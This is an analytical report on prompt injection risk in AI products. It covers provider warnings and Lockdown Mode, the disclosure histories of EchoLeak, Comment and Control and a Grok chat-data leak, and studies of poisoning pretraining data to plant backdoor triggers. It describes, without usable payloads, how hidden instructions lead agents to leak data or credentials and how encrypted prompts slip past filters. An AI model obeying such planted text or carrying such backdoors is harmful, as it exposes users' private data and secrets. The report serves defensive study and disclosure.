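- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, although users can still upload their own.
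- On personal accounts, connected apps lose live access to outside services, and the ability to change things there, wherever this conflicts with the mode's protections.

Most of these restrictions target the last step of a data theft, when the data is sent to the attacker. Opening a web page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an address can contain extra text, such as a line from somebody's email. An attacker who tricks an assistant into opening such an address on the attacker's own site can read the line in the site's records. Loading an image can leak data in the same way.

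While Lockdown Mode is on, browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network, even if an attacker has fooled the model. An attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets past a model or filter trained to recognise suspicious requests, but this restriction does not depend on recognising them. OpenAI calls such restrictions "deterministic" and says it disabled some features entirely because it could not give strong guarantees of this kind for them. The design follows David C's advice to limit what a successful injection can achieve.

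Willison's related rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", is that data theft becomes possible when one system has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, and he thinks the ability to send information out is the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful. He praised Lockdown Mode for doing this without relying on another AI system that an attacker could also fool. He then concluded that ChatGPT in its default settings does not provide robust protection against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data.

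OpenAI said in February that most users do not need Lockdown Mode. According to Willison, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said in June that it suits people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. This is reasonable if attackers pick their targets, but less reassuring if they plant an instruction on a popular page, where an ordinary user's assistant is as exposed as an executive's.

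OpenAI is open about the limits of Lockdown Mode. Hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT through a saved web page or an uploaded file and make its answers wrong, as in the hotel example. Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and they will be most tempted to when they need the live web. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents all data leaks, because data may still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

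In workplaces that manage their own accounts, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI rates any use of an untrusted app as high risk, along with any action by a trusted app if an outsider might see the result, and rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk. These ratings are much more useful than a label with only one level, but they appear in OpenAI's advice to administrators, where ordinary users are unlikely to look.

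Most confusingly, OpenAI uses internet access in Codex as its standard example of an "Elevated Risk" feature but says that Lockdown Mode does not affect it. A developer who saw the label and turned on Lockdown Mode would get no protection for that feature. The help page for the labels doesn't mention Lockdown Mode.

Fixed restrictions can have holes too. Anthropic's chat product has a rule that Claude may open only web addresses that the user typed or its search tool returned. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, found that the rule also allowed links on pages Claude had already opened, and used them to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the hole by no longer letting Claude open those links. A provider can describe a repair like this to users in one sentence, but it can't do the same for training that makes a model somewhat harder to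 fool.

### The warnings in Windows and Claude in Chrome

Microsoft and Anthropic have published warnings about agents that can do more on an ordinary person's computer than Codex usually can. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) covers Windows agents that click, type and work with files for the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* covers a browser extension that does similar things on websites.

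| Feature | When the user sees the warning | Harm it names | What it asks the user to do | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access in Codex | On the settings screen, with more in the documentation | Prompt injection, stolen code or secrets, malware, licence problems | Allow only necessary sites and request types; review the output and work log | Off |
| Agentic features in Windows | During set-up, in a dialog the user must acknowledge, with more on a support page | Data theft, malware installation | Read about the security implications and understand them | Off; only an administrator can turn them on |
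| Claude in Chrome | In a help article; during a task, if a safety check pauses an action | Unintended actions, such as sharing bank statements; data theft | Use trusted sites, keep sensitive accounts away from the agent, watch for odd behaviour, stop and report it | Absent until the user installs it; the newer side panel then approves actions automatically |

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "cross-prompt injection", a name that will mean nothing to most people. "Malware installation", however, is among the easiest harms in the table for a non-specialist to understand.

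Microsoft's advice became weaker within weeks. Its November 2025 wording, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*, told people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". The version updated on 5 December recommends that people read the information and understand the implications. It no longer implies that somebody who does not understand cross-prompt injection should leave the feature off.

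Over the same period, however, Microsoft improved the controls. At first, turning the setting on gave agents access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures, and users could withdraw that access only by turning the setting off. In newer preview versions, Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests access to these folders, and the user can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. Users don't need to know anything about prompt injection to decide whether an agent should see their documents. These controls probably protect them more than any rewording of the warning would.

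The dialog still might not reach everyone who uses a shared computer. According to It's FOSS's *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware*, the person enabling the features has to acknowledge the warning. But PC Gamer pointed out that the features are then on for every user. If a parent accepts the warning on a family computer, a teenager who later tries an agent might never see it.

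Anthropic's help article gives far more advice. It tells users to start with trusted sites, to keep banking and health accounts in a separate browser profile, and to stop if Claude changes the subject, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. It strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Anthropic also gives an attack success rate, which OpenAI's label and Microsoft's warning do not. In November 2026, however, the figure was still for Opus 4.8, an older model, and covered known attack techniques.

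Some of this advice conflicts with the way Anthropic promotes the product. Its August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, recommends the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals and says it works with the user's existing logins. Many internal dashboards display sensitive company data. Anthropic also tells users to avoid sites with content from unknown people, which, taken literally, rules out most email inboxes and anything with customer reviews. An employee who followed all the safety advice would have little use for the features in the announcement.

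### Whether warnings move responsibility to users

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the University of Sydney (2025) published an article accusing the company of "quietly shifting the burden of safety onto unsuspecting consumers". Willison complained on launch day that, as far as he could see, the browser's main defence was to expect the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. Stuckey published a fuller account of the defences the next day.

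In January 2026, Anthropic gave similar advice to users of Cowork, a desktop agent for people who do not write code, telling them to monitor Claude for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, replied that it was not fair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". Such users do not know what an injection looks like, and often there is no visible sign of one. An agent comparing hotels, for example, normally opens many unfamiliar websites, and a request that leaks data may look like all the others.

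Watching an agent is hard work even for somebody who knows what to look for. In December 2025 Willison used Claude in Chrome to find a setting in his Cloudflare account. It took one minute and 45 seconds, and he "watched what it was doing here like a hawk". He was happy with the result, but people use agents largely so that they can do something else while the agent works.

Anthropic's own evidence supports his objection. Willison reports a test for its coding tool in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, while Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of such actions. Anthropic published these results to justify making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It advises Claude in Chrome users to review proposed actions, and to switch to manual approval if they want to see every one. If people do no better in a browser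 than in the test, that advice directs cautious users towards the weaker protection.

In the same help article, under "Your responsibility", Anthropic says users remain responsible for all browser actions Claude performs on their behalf, including purchases, messages and changes to data. It doesn't explain whether a purchase caused by a hidden instruction counts as being on the user's behalf, which is what a victim would most want to know. This section and the missing warranties for OpenAI's labelled features make it hard to dismiss the charge that providers are shifting responsibility to users.

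OpenAI thinks that some users may be comfortable with the risks, and that users should be free to decide whether and how to use these features, especially with private data. This view has some merit, because the user knows whether a folder contains holiday photographs or a client's medical records and the provider does not. A student with a practice project also has much less to lose from a leak than a hospital, so a ban that suited the hospital would be pointless for the student.

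Users can choose freely only if they have some idea of what they are choosing. A developer who enables internet access in Codex comes close to this, because access is off by default and the decision is about named sites. A user who sees an "Elevated Risk" label knows that a risk exists but cannot tell whether it is worth taking. On a shared Windows computer, the person who accepted the risk may not be the person who uses the agent. Similarly, an inbox contains messages from other people, who have not agreed to the risk.

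The providers also reply that warnings only supplement other protections. OpenAI says the label adds visibility and control "on top of the existing protections", which include sandboxing, monitoring and measures against leaks through web addresses. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of attacks, scans web content for injections before Claude acts on it, and checks each action against the user's original request. Microsoft gives each agent its own Windows account, separate from the user's. These protections are substantial, and Willison's early suspicion that the main defence was the user watching the agent doesn't describe the current products.

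It is less clear how far users can rely on protections they cannot inspect. Claude in Chrome approves actions with the same automatic check as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code that he said got past this check 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the check blocked Claude from doing so. As Willison later acknowledged, this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. The attack also targeted a coding tool, where an agent can run programs. Even so, the check failed to provide the protection that users of both products rely on it for.

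Providers should still warn users, because dropping the warnings would leave them with the same risk and less information. Willison credited Anthropic with being honest that it could not guarantee to stop every future attack. The objection is to what a warning asks people to do, which differs between two Atlas features that Fortune (2025) described at the product's launch. "Watch Mode" is meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites, so it depends on their paying attention and recognising trouble. "Logged out mode" lets the agent work without the user's account credentials, and Willison reported that OpenAI recommended it for any task that does not need them. Users can follow that recommendation before the task begins, without recognising an attack.

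## Three prompt injection flaws and what users were told

Once a researcher has reported a particular flaw, the provider can tell users much more than it can in a settings-screen warning that has to cover any possible attack. It can tell them which product is affected, whether a fix exists and what to check. Between January 2025 and June 2026, researchers reported such flaws to Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and xAI. Microsoft published a notice after fixing its product. In the other cases, most users could find out only from the researchers or the press.

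### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot might later retrieve and follow. Copilot could then send company data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak.

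BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* dates the flaw's discovery to January 2025 and Microsoft's server-side fix to May. Microsoft reserved an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, on 9 April and published it on 11 June, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Customers therefore heard about the flaw roughly five months after its discovery, when it was already fixed.

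In a notice reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft states that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that users don't need to do anything, and that the CVE identifier exists "to provide further transparency". The notice also marks the flaw as not exploited. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* repeated these assurances and reported a critical severity score of 9.3.

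CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, published lower ratings in July. Microsoft had assumed that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data. NIST assumed neither, and its ratings work out at 7.5, which is high but not critical. Both positions are defensible, because Copilot exists to read other products' data, so a leaked email could count as damage to Copilot or to the email system.

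### What an identifier adds when nobody has to update

A CVE identifier normally helps people find software they need to update. A company runs a scanner that compares the versions on its computers with a list of known flaws and flags the old ones. A scanner can't do this for Copilot, which runs on Microsoft's servers. The EchoLeak record has a dash in place of the affected version, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* includes the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

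The identifier is still useful for finding out what happened before the repair. A law firm that used Copilot in the spring of 2025 could learn from the record that a stranger might have extracted client files by sending an email. It could search its mail for suspicious messages from that period, review which files Copilot could read, and ask Microsoft how it had ruled out exploitation. The firm might need the answers to work out its legal duties to clients. Outsiders can also use the records to count Copilot's flaws and compare Microsoft with its competitors.

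For an investigation like this, knowing when an attacker could first have used the flaw and when the repair took effect would help more than a version number. Without those dates, the firm would not know how much of its mail to search.

Microsoft was right that users did not need to do anything to repair the flaw, but a company with confidential files within Copilot's reach might still have wanted to investigate. Customers cannot inspect the records behind Microsoft's assurance that nobody had exploited the flaw. BeyondMachines cautiously reported that Microsoft said it had no evidence of exploitation. By the time the claim reached a Norton community forum, in a post titled *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it had become "no users were ever affected". Microsoft could have prevented some of this drift by describing which records it had searched and how far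 back they went.

Telling people that they have nothing to install is useful because the advice in security databases tends to be written as if they did. CVEfeed advised readers to update Copilot to the latest version. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-32711* suggested isolating the affected system if it could not be patched immediately. An administrator who followed this advice would have looked for a nonexistent update to fix a flaw that Microsoft had already repaired.

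In its notice *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, Microsoft again told customers that they did not need to take any action to resolve a later Copilot flaw.

### Comment and Control

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Its GitHub Actions service runs tasks automatically, for example when someone proposes a change. Some companies use it to run AI agents that review code or answer bug reports. Security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, hid instructions in the titles and comments that these agents read. The agents then exposed credentials, the secret keys and tokens that give software access to other services.

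Guan published the attack in April 2026 under the name "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The first two could start work on a malicious post without anyone at the victim's company doing anything. A developer first had to assign the post to Copilot.

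All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan, but they disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic received his report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, which it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. It also revised the "security considerations" in the tool's documentation.

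Anthropic responded by blocking one command the attack had used. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method still worked in principle and that an attacker would only need to change the details, though he had not attempted a full bypass. He wanted Anthropic to give the agent only the tools a security review requires.

Google paid $1,337 and added instructions to the system prompt telling Gemini to be more careful. Guan objected that the agent kept the same tools, so an attacker who got past the new instructions could do as much damage as before.

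GitHub at first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It later reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but classified the problem as an architectural limitation it already knew about. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Guan bypassed all three layers of protection that GitHub had built around the agent. The same month, GitHub published plans for credentials with narrower permissions and a firewall on outgoing traffic in GitHub Actions. Both would limit what an agent can leak after a successful injection.

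When The Next Web published its article, the companies had paid a total of $1,937 for flaws that one of them rated close to the maximum severity. None had issued a security advisory, assigned a CVE identifier, or alerted users. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, 2025) looks at AI companies' disclosure policies more broadly.

### Guan's argument about old versions

Guan's main complaint is about users who stay on an old version. A team can "pin" one of these tools to an exact version, which it then keeps using until somebody changes the setting. Careful teams often do this so that they don't automatically receive a later release that an attacker has tampered with. They then rely on security notices to tell them when to upgrade. Their scanners don't report a flaw that has no CVE identifier, and their security staff have nothing to act on if no advisory is published.

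The argument applies most clearly to the Anthropic and Google tools. GitHub runs much of Copilot Agent itself, so its users have less control over which version they get. A warning would still have helped them, since GitHub's explanation implied that the weakness would remain until GitHub changed the design.

Anthropic's documentation change reached people who read that page after the update. Someone installing the tool for the first time might well see it, but a team that had set it up a year earlier and left the agent running unattended would have no reason to look.

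The Next Web suggests that providers stayed silent because they have no established process for disclosing flaws in AI agents and the available repairs are only partial. A provider might fairly worry that an advisory with a "fixed" version would make users think they were safe when a reworded attack could still succeed.

But Microsoft had assigned a CVE identifier to EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, ten months before Guan published. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers got a CVE record even though they had nothing to install. Users of Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft also owns, got none, though they could have changed how they used the tool. The Next Web itself mentions three earlier CVE identifiers for flaws in an Anthropic tool that connects AI systems to code repositories. The CVE process may fit prompt injection badly, but both companies had used it before.

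Anthropic could also have described the partial repairs in the advisory. It could have told users to install the new version, explained that this version blocked only one route, and advised them to keep valuable credentials out of any workflow in which the agent reads text written by strangers. Teams could have followed that last piece of advice even without a repair.

The Next Web overstates its evidence when it says that attackers are already exploiting such vulnerabilities. It describes an attack on another company's purchasing agent, but no case of a criminal using Guan's method. There was still a case for an advisory, because Anthropic knew by November 2025 that an outsider could steal credentials from a tool its customers used for security reviews, and about five months passed before Guan told those customers.

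### Whether Anthropic's practice changed

Anthropic did publish an advisory two months later for a separate flaw in Claude Code. The tool could open any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking permission. An attacker who got Claude to read hidden instructions could use those visits to leak files or command output. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw 6.0, or medium, and lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163.

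The security group Novee reported the flaw through HackerOne, which handles such reports for companies. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* dates Anthropic's advisory to 13 June 2026. In the text reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, Anthropic tells people with automatic updates that they already have the fix and advises everyone else to install the latest version. A user can read this advice in a few seconds and know which group they are in.

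Other organisations then passed the warning on, so it could reach users without Anthropic knowing who they were. GitLab, another service for storing code, listed the flaw for developers under the date 17 June in its *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). OSV records that the CVE identifier was published at 17:06 UTC on 23 June. By 18:01, the software company Red Hat had opened a tracking entry, *CVE-2026-54316 claude-code* (2026). Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) carried the notice the same day in its *CVE-2026-54316* (2026).

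Red Hat's response also shows that Guan's concern about old versions is realistic. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* states that its product OpenShift Dev Spaces ships Claude Code 2.1.138, an affected version. Red Hat had deferred the fix and had no workaround that met its standards. Its customers could remain exposed after Anthropic fixed Claude Code, but they at least had a public record explaining why. They could also use the temporary measures that Wiz lists, such as keeping credentials away from Claude Code when it reads untrusted material.

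The Hugging Face flaw resembled an ordinary software defect, which probably explains Anthropic's different response better than the criticism in April does. Anthropic had approved a whole site when it should have approved only parts of it, and one new version corrected the mistake. The code-review tool's broad access to commands and credentials was harder to describe as a single error. The evidence that the criticism changed Anthropic's policy is weak, because its products already had CVE identifiers before April.

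If that is the reason, the practice has its priorities backwards for users. Anthropic had issued a public notice for a flaw rated 6.0 but, when Guan published, none for one rated 9.4. The two scores may come from different versions of the CVSS formula, so the exact gap means little, but Anthropic clearly rated the second flaw as more serious. The June advisory also did not help people running an old copy of Claude Code Security Review, because it covered a different problem.

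### The Grok leak

On 20 August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published *Grok chat history leak*, a report on xAI's chatbot. In the attack it describes, a user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted instructions, and Grok decrypts them with its code tool and follows them. Grok sends the attacker the text of the current chat, along with the user's name, approximate location and subscription level. Filters miss the instructions because they inspect the page without decrypting it.

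Adversa AI calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user has to ask for the summary. After that, Grok shows no warning and doesn't ask for approval.

The researchers had reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, reports that xAI accepted and confirmed the report but did not reply about a fix. The researchers wrote again on 4 and 10 August without an answer. The attack still worked on 19 August, and they published the next day, 78 days after their first report. This was slightly early, since many security researchers allow a company 90 days, but xAI had not asked for more time or given a timetable.

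xAI does not appear to have told users anything. РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты*, citing The Register, reported that SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, declined to comment. At the end of August, Xakep found no repair, temporary protection or CVE identifier, and no report of a repair seems to have appeared since. xAI could have repaired the flaw without announcing it, in which case users would have no way of knowing when the danger ended.

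Researchers had already had trouble getting xAI to act on a similar problem. In 2024 Johann Rehberger reported several weaknesses in Grok, including one that leaked chat messages and the user's internet address. In Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, he writes that he found a way around xAI's first fix, and that xAI closed his new report, saying the flaw had no practical impact. Three volunteers reproduced the leak on their own accounts at the first attempt. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quotes him as saying that xAI had closed all of his reports as "Informational". xAI handled the 2026 report better in one respect, since it accepted the finding.

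The evidence for the new attack comes from a small test. Xakep reports that the researchers made 20 attempts on the web version of Grok 4.5 Fast and that about 40% succeeded. Eight successes out of 20 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 19% to 64%. Most failures happened because Grok made a mistake decrypting the instructions, not because it recognised an attack, so a model that was better at running code might have been more vulnerable.

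The researchers tested only the current conversation, not older chats or saved memories. "Chat history" in Adversa AI's title means the messages in one chat, which many readers would not guess. The company sells protection for AI agents, so it had a reason to present the flaw dramatically, but it withheld the working instructions, and xAI accepted its report.

Second-hand accounts were less careful. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), a partly machine-generated entry, lists passwords among the stolen data and links the flaw directly to harm, although Adversa AI had reported its own tests, not attacks on real victims. The passwords may come from a different story, because SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions a separate attack that week in which Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked a password. A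 short statement from xAI could have corrected the record.

Users could have protected themselves if they had known. Someone who had discussed a medical problem with Grok could have started a new chat before asking about an unfamiliar web page. An attacker might still have obtained their name and location, but not the medical discussion. Anyone unwilling to reveal even that much could have read the page themselves. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) explained the attack for ordinary readers and urged caution about giving assistants access to browsers, code tools and private data. Most of Adversa AI's advice concerned the software around the model, which only xAI could change in Grok.

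The researchers used a related method to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content. РБК-Украина reports that they could not steal data in the same way, because Gemini's code tool had no direct connection to outside websites. They had not reported the method to Google, whose reward programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the method worked much less often, and they did not know whether Google had improved its filters or changed the model.

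### Central repair and user updates

| | EchoLeak | Comment and Control | Grok leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | January 2025 | October 2025, to Anthropic | 3 June 2026 |
| Repaired | May 2025, on Microsoft's servers | Partly, by Anthropic and Google; GitHub planned wider protections | No repair reported |
| Public disclosure | 11 June 2025, in Microsoft's CVE notice | April 2026, by Guan | 20 August 2026, by Adversa AI |
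| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | None at publication | None by the end of August 2026 |
| Severity | 9.3 from Microsoft; NVD's ratings give 7.5 | 9.4 from Anthropic | No CVE score |
| What the provider told users | Repaired, not exploited, no action needed | Anthropic revised its documentation; no company issued an advisory | No public statement reported |
| What users could have done with a notice | Limit Copilot's access before the repair; look for suspicious emails afterwards | Update, replace credentials, check comments and logs, restrict the agent | Start a new chat before summarising a page, or avoid the feature |

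Microsoft could protect every Copilot customer at once by changing its own servers, so telling users late was less dangerous once the repair was in place. This also gave Microsoft a reasonable argument for saying nothing before then, since a notice in February 2025 might have helped attackers find EchoLeak while customers waited for the repair. That argument is weaker for customers with a lot to lose, such as a bank that might have switched Copilot off until May if it had known.

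xAI had the same ability to protect everyone and, as far as anyone outside the company can tell, had not used it by the time Adversa AI published. Grok users could not install a repair themselves. The longer a provider leaves a hosted service unrepaired, the harder it is to justify keeping users in the dark, because avoiding the feature is the only protection they have.

When users must install a fix themselves, they remain exposed until they do, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what changed. A provider that stays silent after releasing a fix therefore helps attackers more than users. Automatic updates reduce the problem, as they did for most Claude Code users, but they don't reach installations pinned to a specific version or copies built into another company's product.

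An update also does not cancel a stolen credential. If an attacker had used Comment and Control to copy a company's key in December 2025, the key could have kept working even after the company installed every later version of the tool. The company would have had to replace the key. In several of Guan's demonstrations, the agent posted the credentials in a GitHub comment or left them in a log, so a customer who knew what to look for could have checked for a theft without the provider's help.

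## Poisoned training data and what providers say about it

The researchers who found EchoLeak and the Grok leak could show the provider a working attack, and the provider could look for the fault in its own product. Poisoned training data rarely provides such direct evidence. The harmful text is scattered among a vast number of web pages, the model may behave normally for months, and the provider may know no more than its customers. The clearest evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models.

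### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of pretraining poisoning up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

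The planted behaviour was harmless. Each model was supposed to produce gibberish when it met a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after further training. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how much less predictable the trigger made its output. On their scale, a rise of 50 means noticeably worse text. A hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

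Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. The poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Each model normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest:

- Smallest model: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training data
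- Largest model: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training data

The backdoor still worked after the poisoned share fell by a factor of almost 22. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

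These results do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a current commercial model. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic adds that getting a particular document into a provider's training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than writing enough documents.

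### Whether poison gets in and stays in

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that difficulty by studying comments that anyone can post under a web page. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers worked on saved copies. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much training data, replaced existing comments with planted text, and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

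Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. The real number could be higher, because many sites have spam protections that can't be seen in a saved page. Commercial providers may also collect and filter text differently.

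Graf and colleagues also tested how planted text affects models trained on it. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer as an assistant, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias after tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

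Another of their tests shows why the figures of 190,000 pages and 250 documents can be combined only to a limited extent. Some training pipelines use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In this test, rewriting removed gibberish like that planted by Souly and colleagues but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. A provider that rewrites its data may therefore be fairly safe from the backdoor in the 250-document experiment but still exposed to ordinary-looking falsehoods.

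In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reported a more worrying result. The team poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. In one version, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, so an employee's ordinary request could set it off without further action by the attacker.

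With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest agent's rate was 10.5% when the trigger was instead a rare string of characters hidden in something it read. Clean training after the poisoning barely weakened the company-name backdoor.

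Reaching 92.7% took about half a million poisoned documents, though. When the team tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again within 32 attempts and in a single training run. Those short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught Souly and colleagues' models to produce gibberish, so harmful actions seem harder to plant. But a 1.4% failure rate would be serious in a product with many users, and these researchers were not trying to find the most efficient attack.

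Model size had opposite effects in the two 2026 studies. Clean tuning erased more of the brand preference in larger models, while the agent backdoor grew stronger as models grew. This may be because clean examples can correct a general bias but don't affect a trigger that the trainers don't know about. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so nobody outside the providers can say with much confidence which effect would be stronger in those.

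### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case outside a laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing their own. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. The project's researchers called the tactic "LLM grooming", though in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* they described the intent only as "potential".

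A month later, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of answers, and 18.2% of answers were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*.

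*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate test, run that April, that found false claims in only 5% of answers. The AI Incident Database has a copy of NewsGuard's longer report, so readers can compare the methods.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three styles: innocent, leading and openly malicious | 13 yes-or-no questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims from Pravda sites |
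| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | About 33% | 5% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. In NewsGuard's malicious prompts, the user wants false material, and a chatbot that supplies it fails differently from one that misleads a curious reader. Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that malicious prompts were more likely to produce false information, but innocent and leading ones did too. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, and three of the thirteen concerned claims that mainstream journalists had already debunked at length.

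Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The criticism about mixing answers is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate count of debunking answers, but outsiders can't tell whether it is right without the classification rules.

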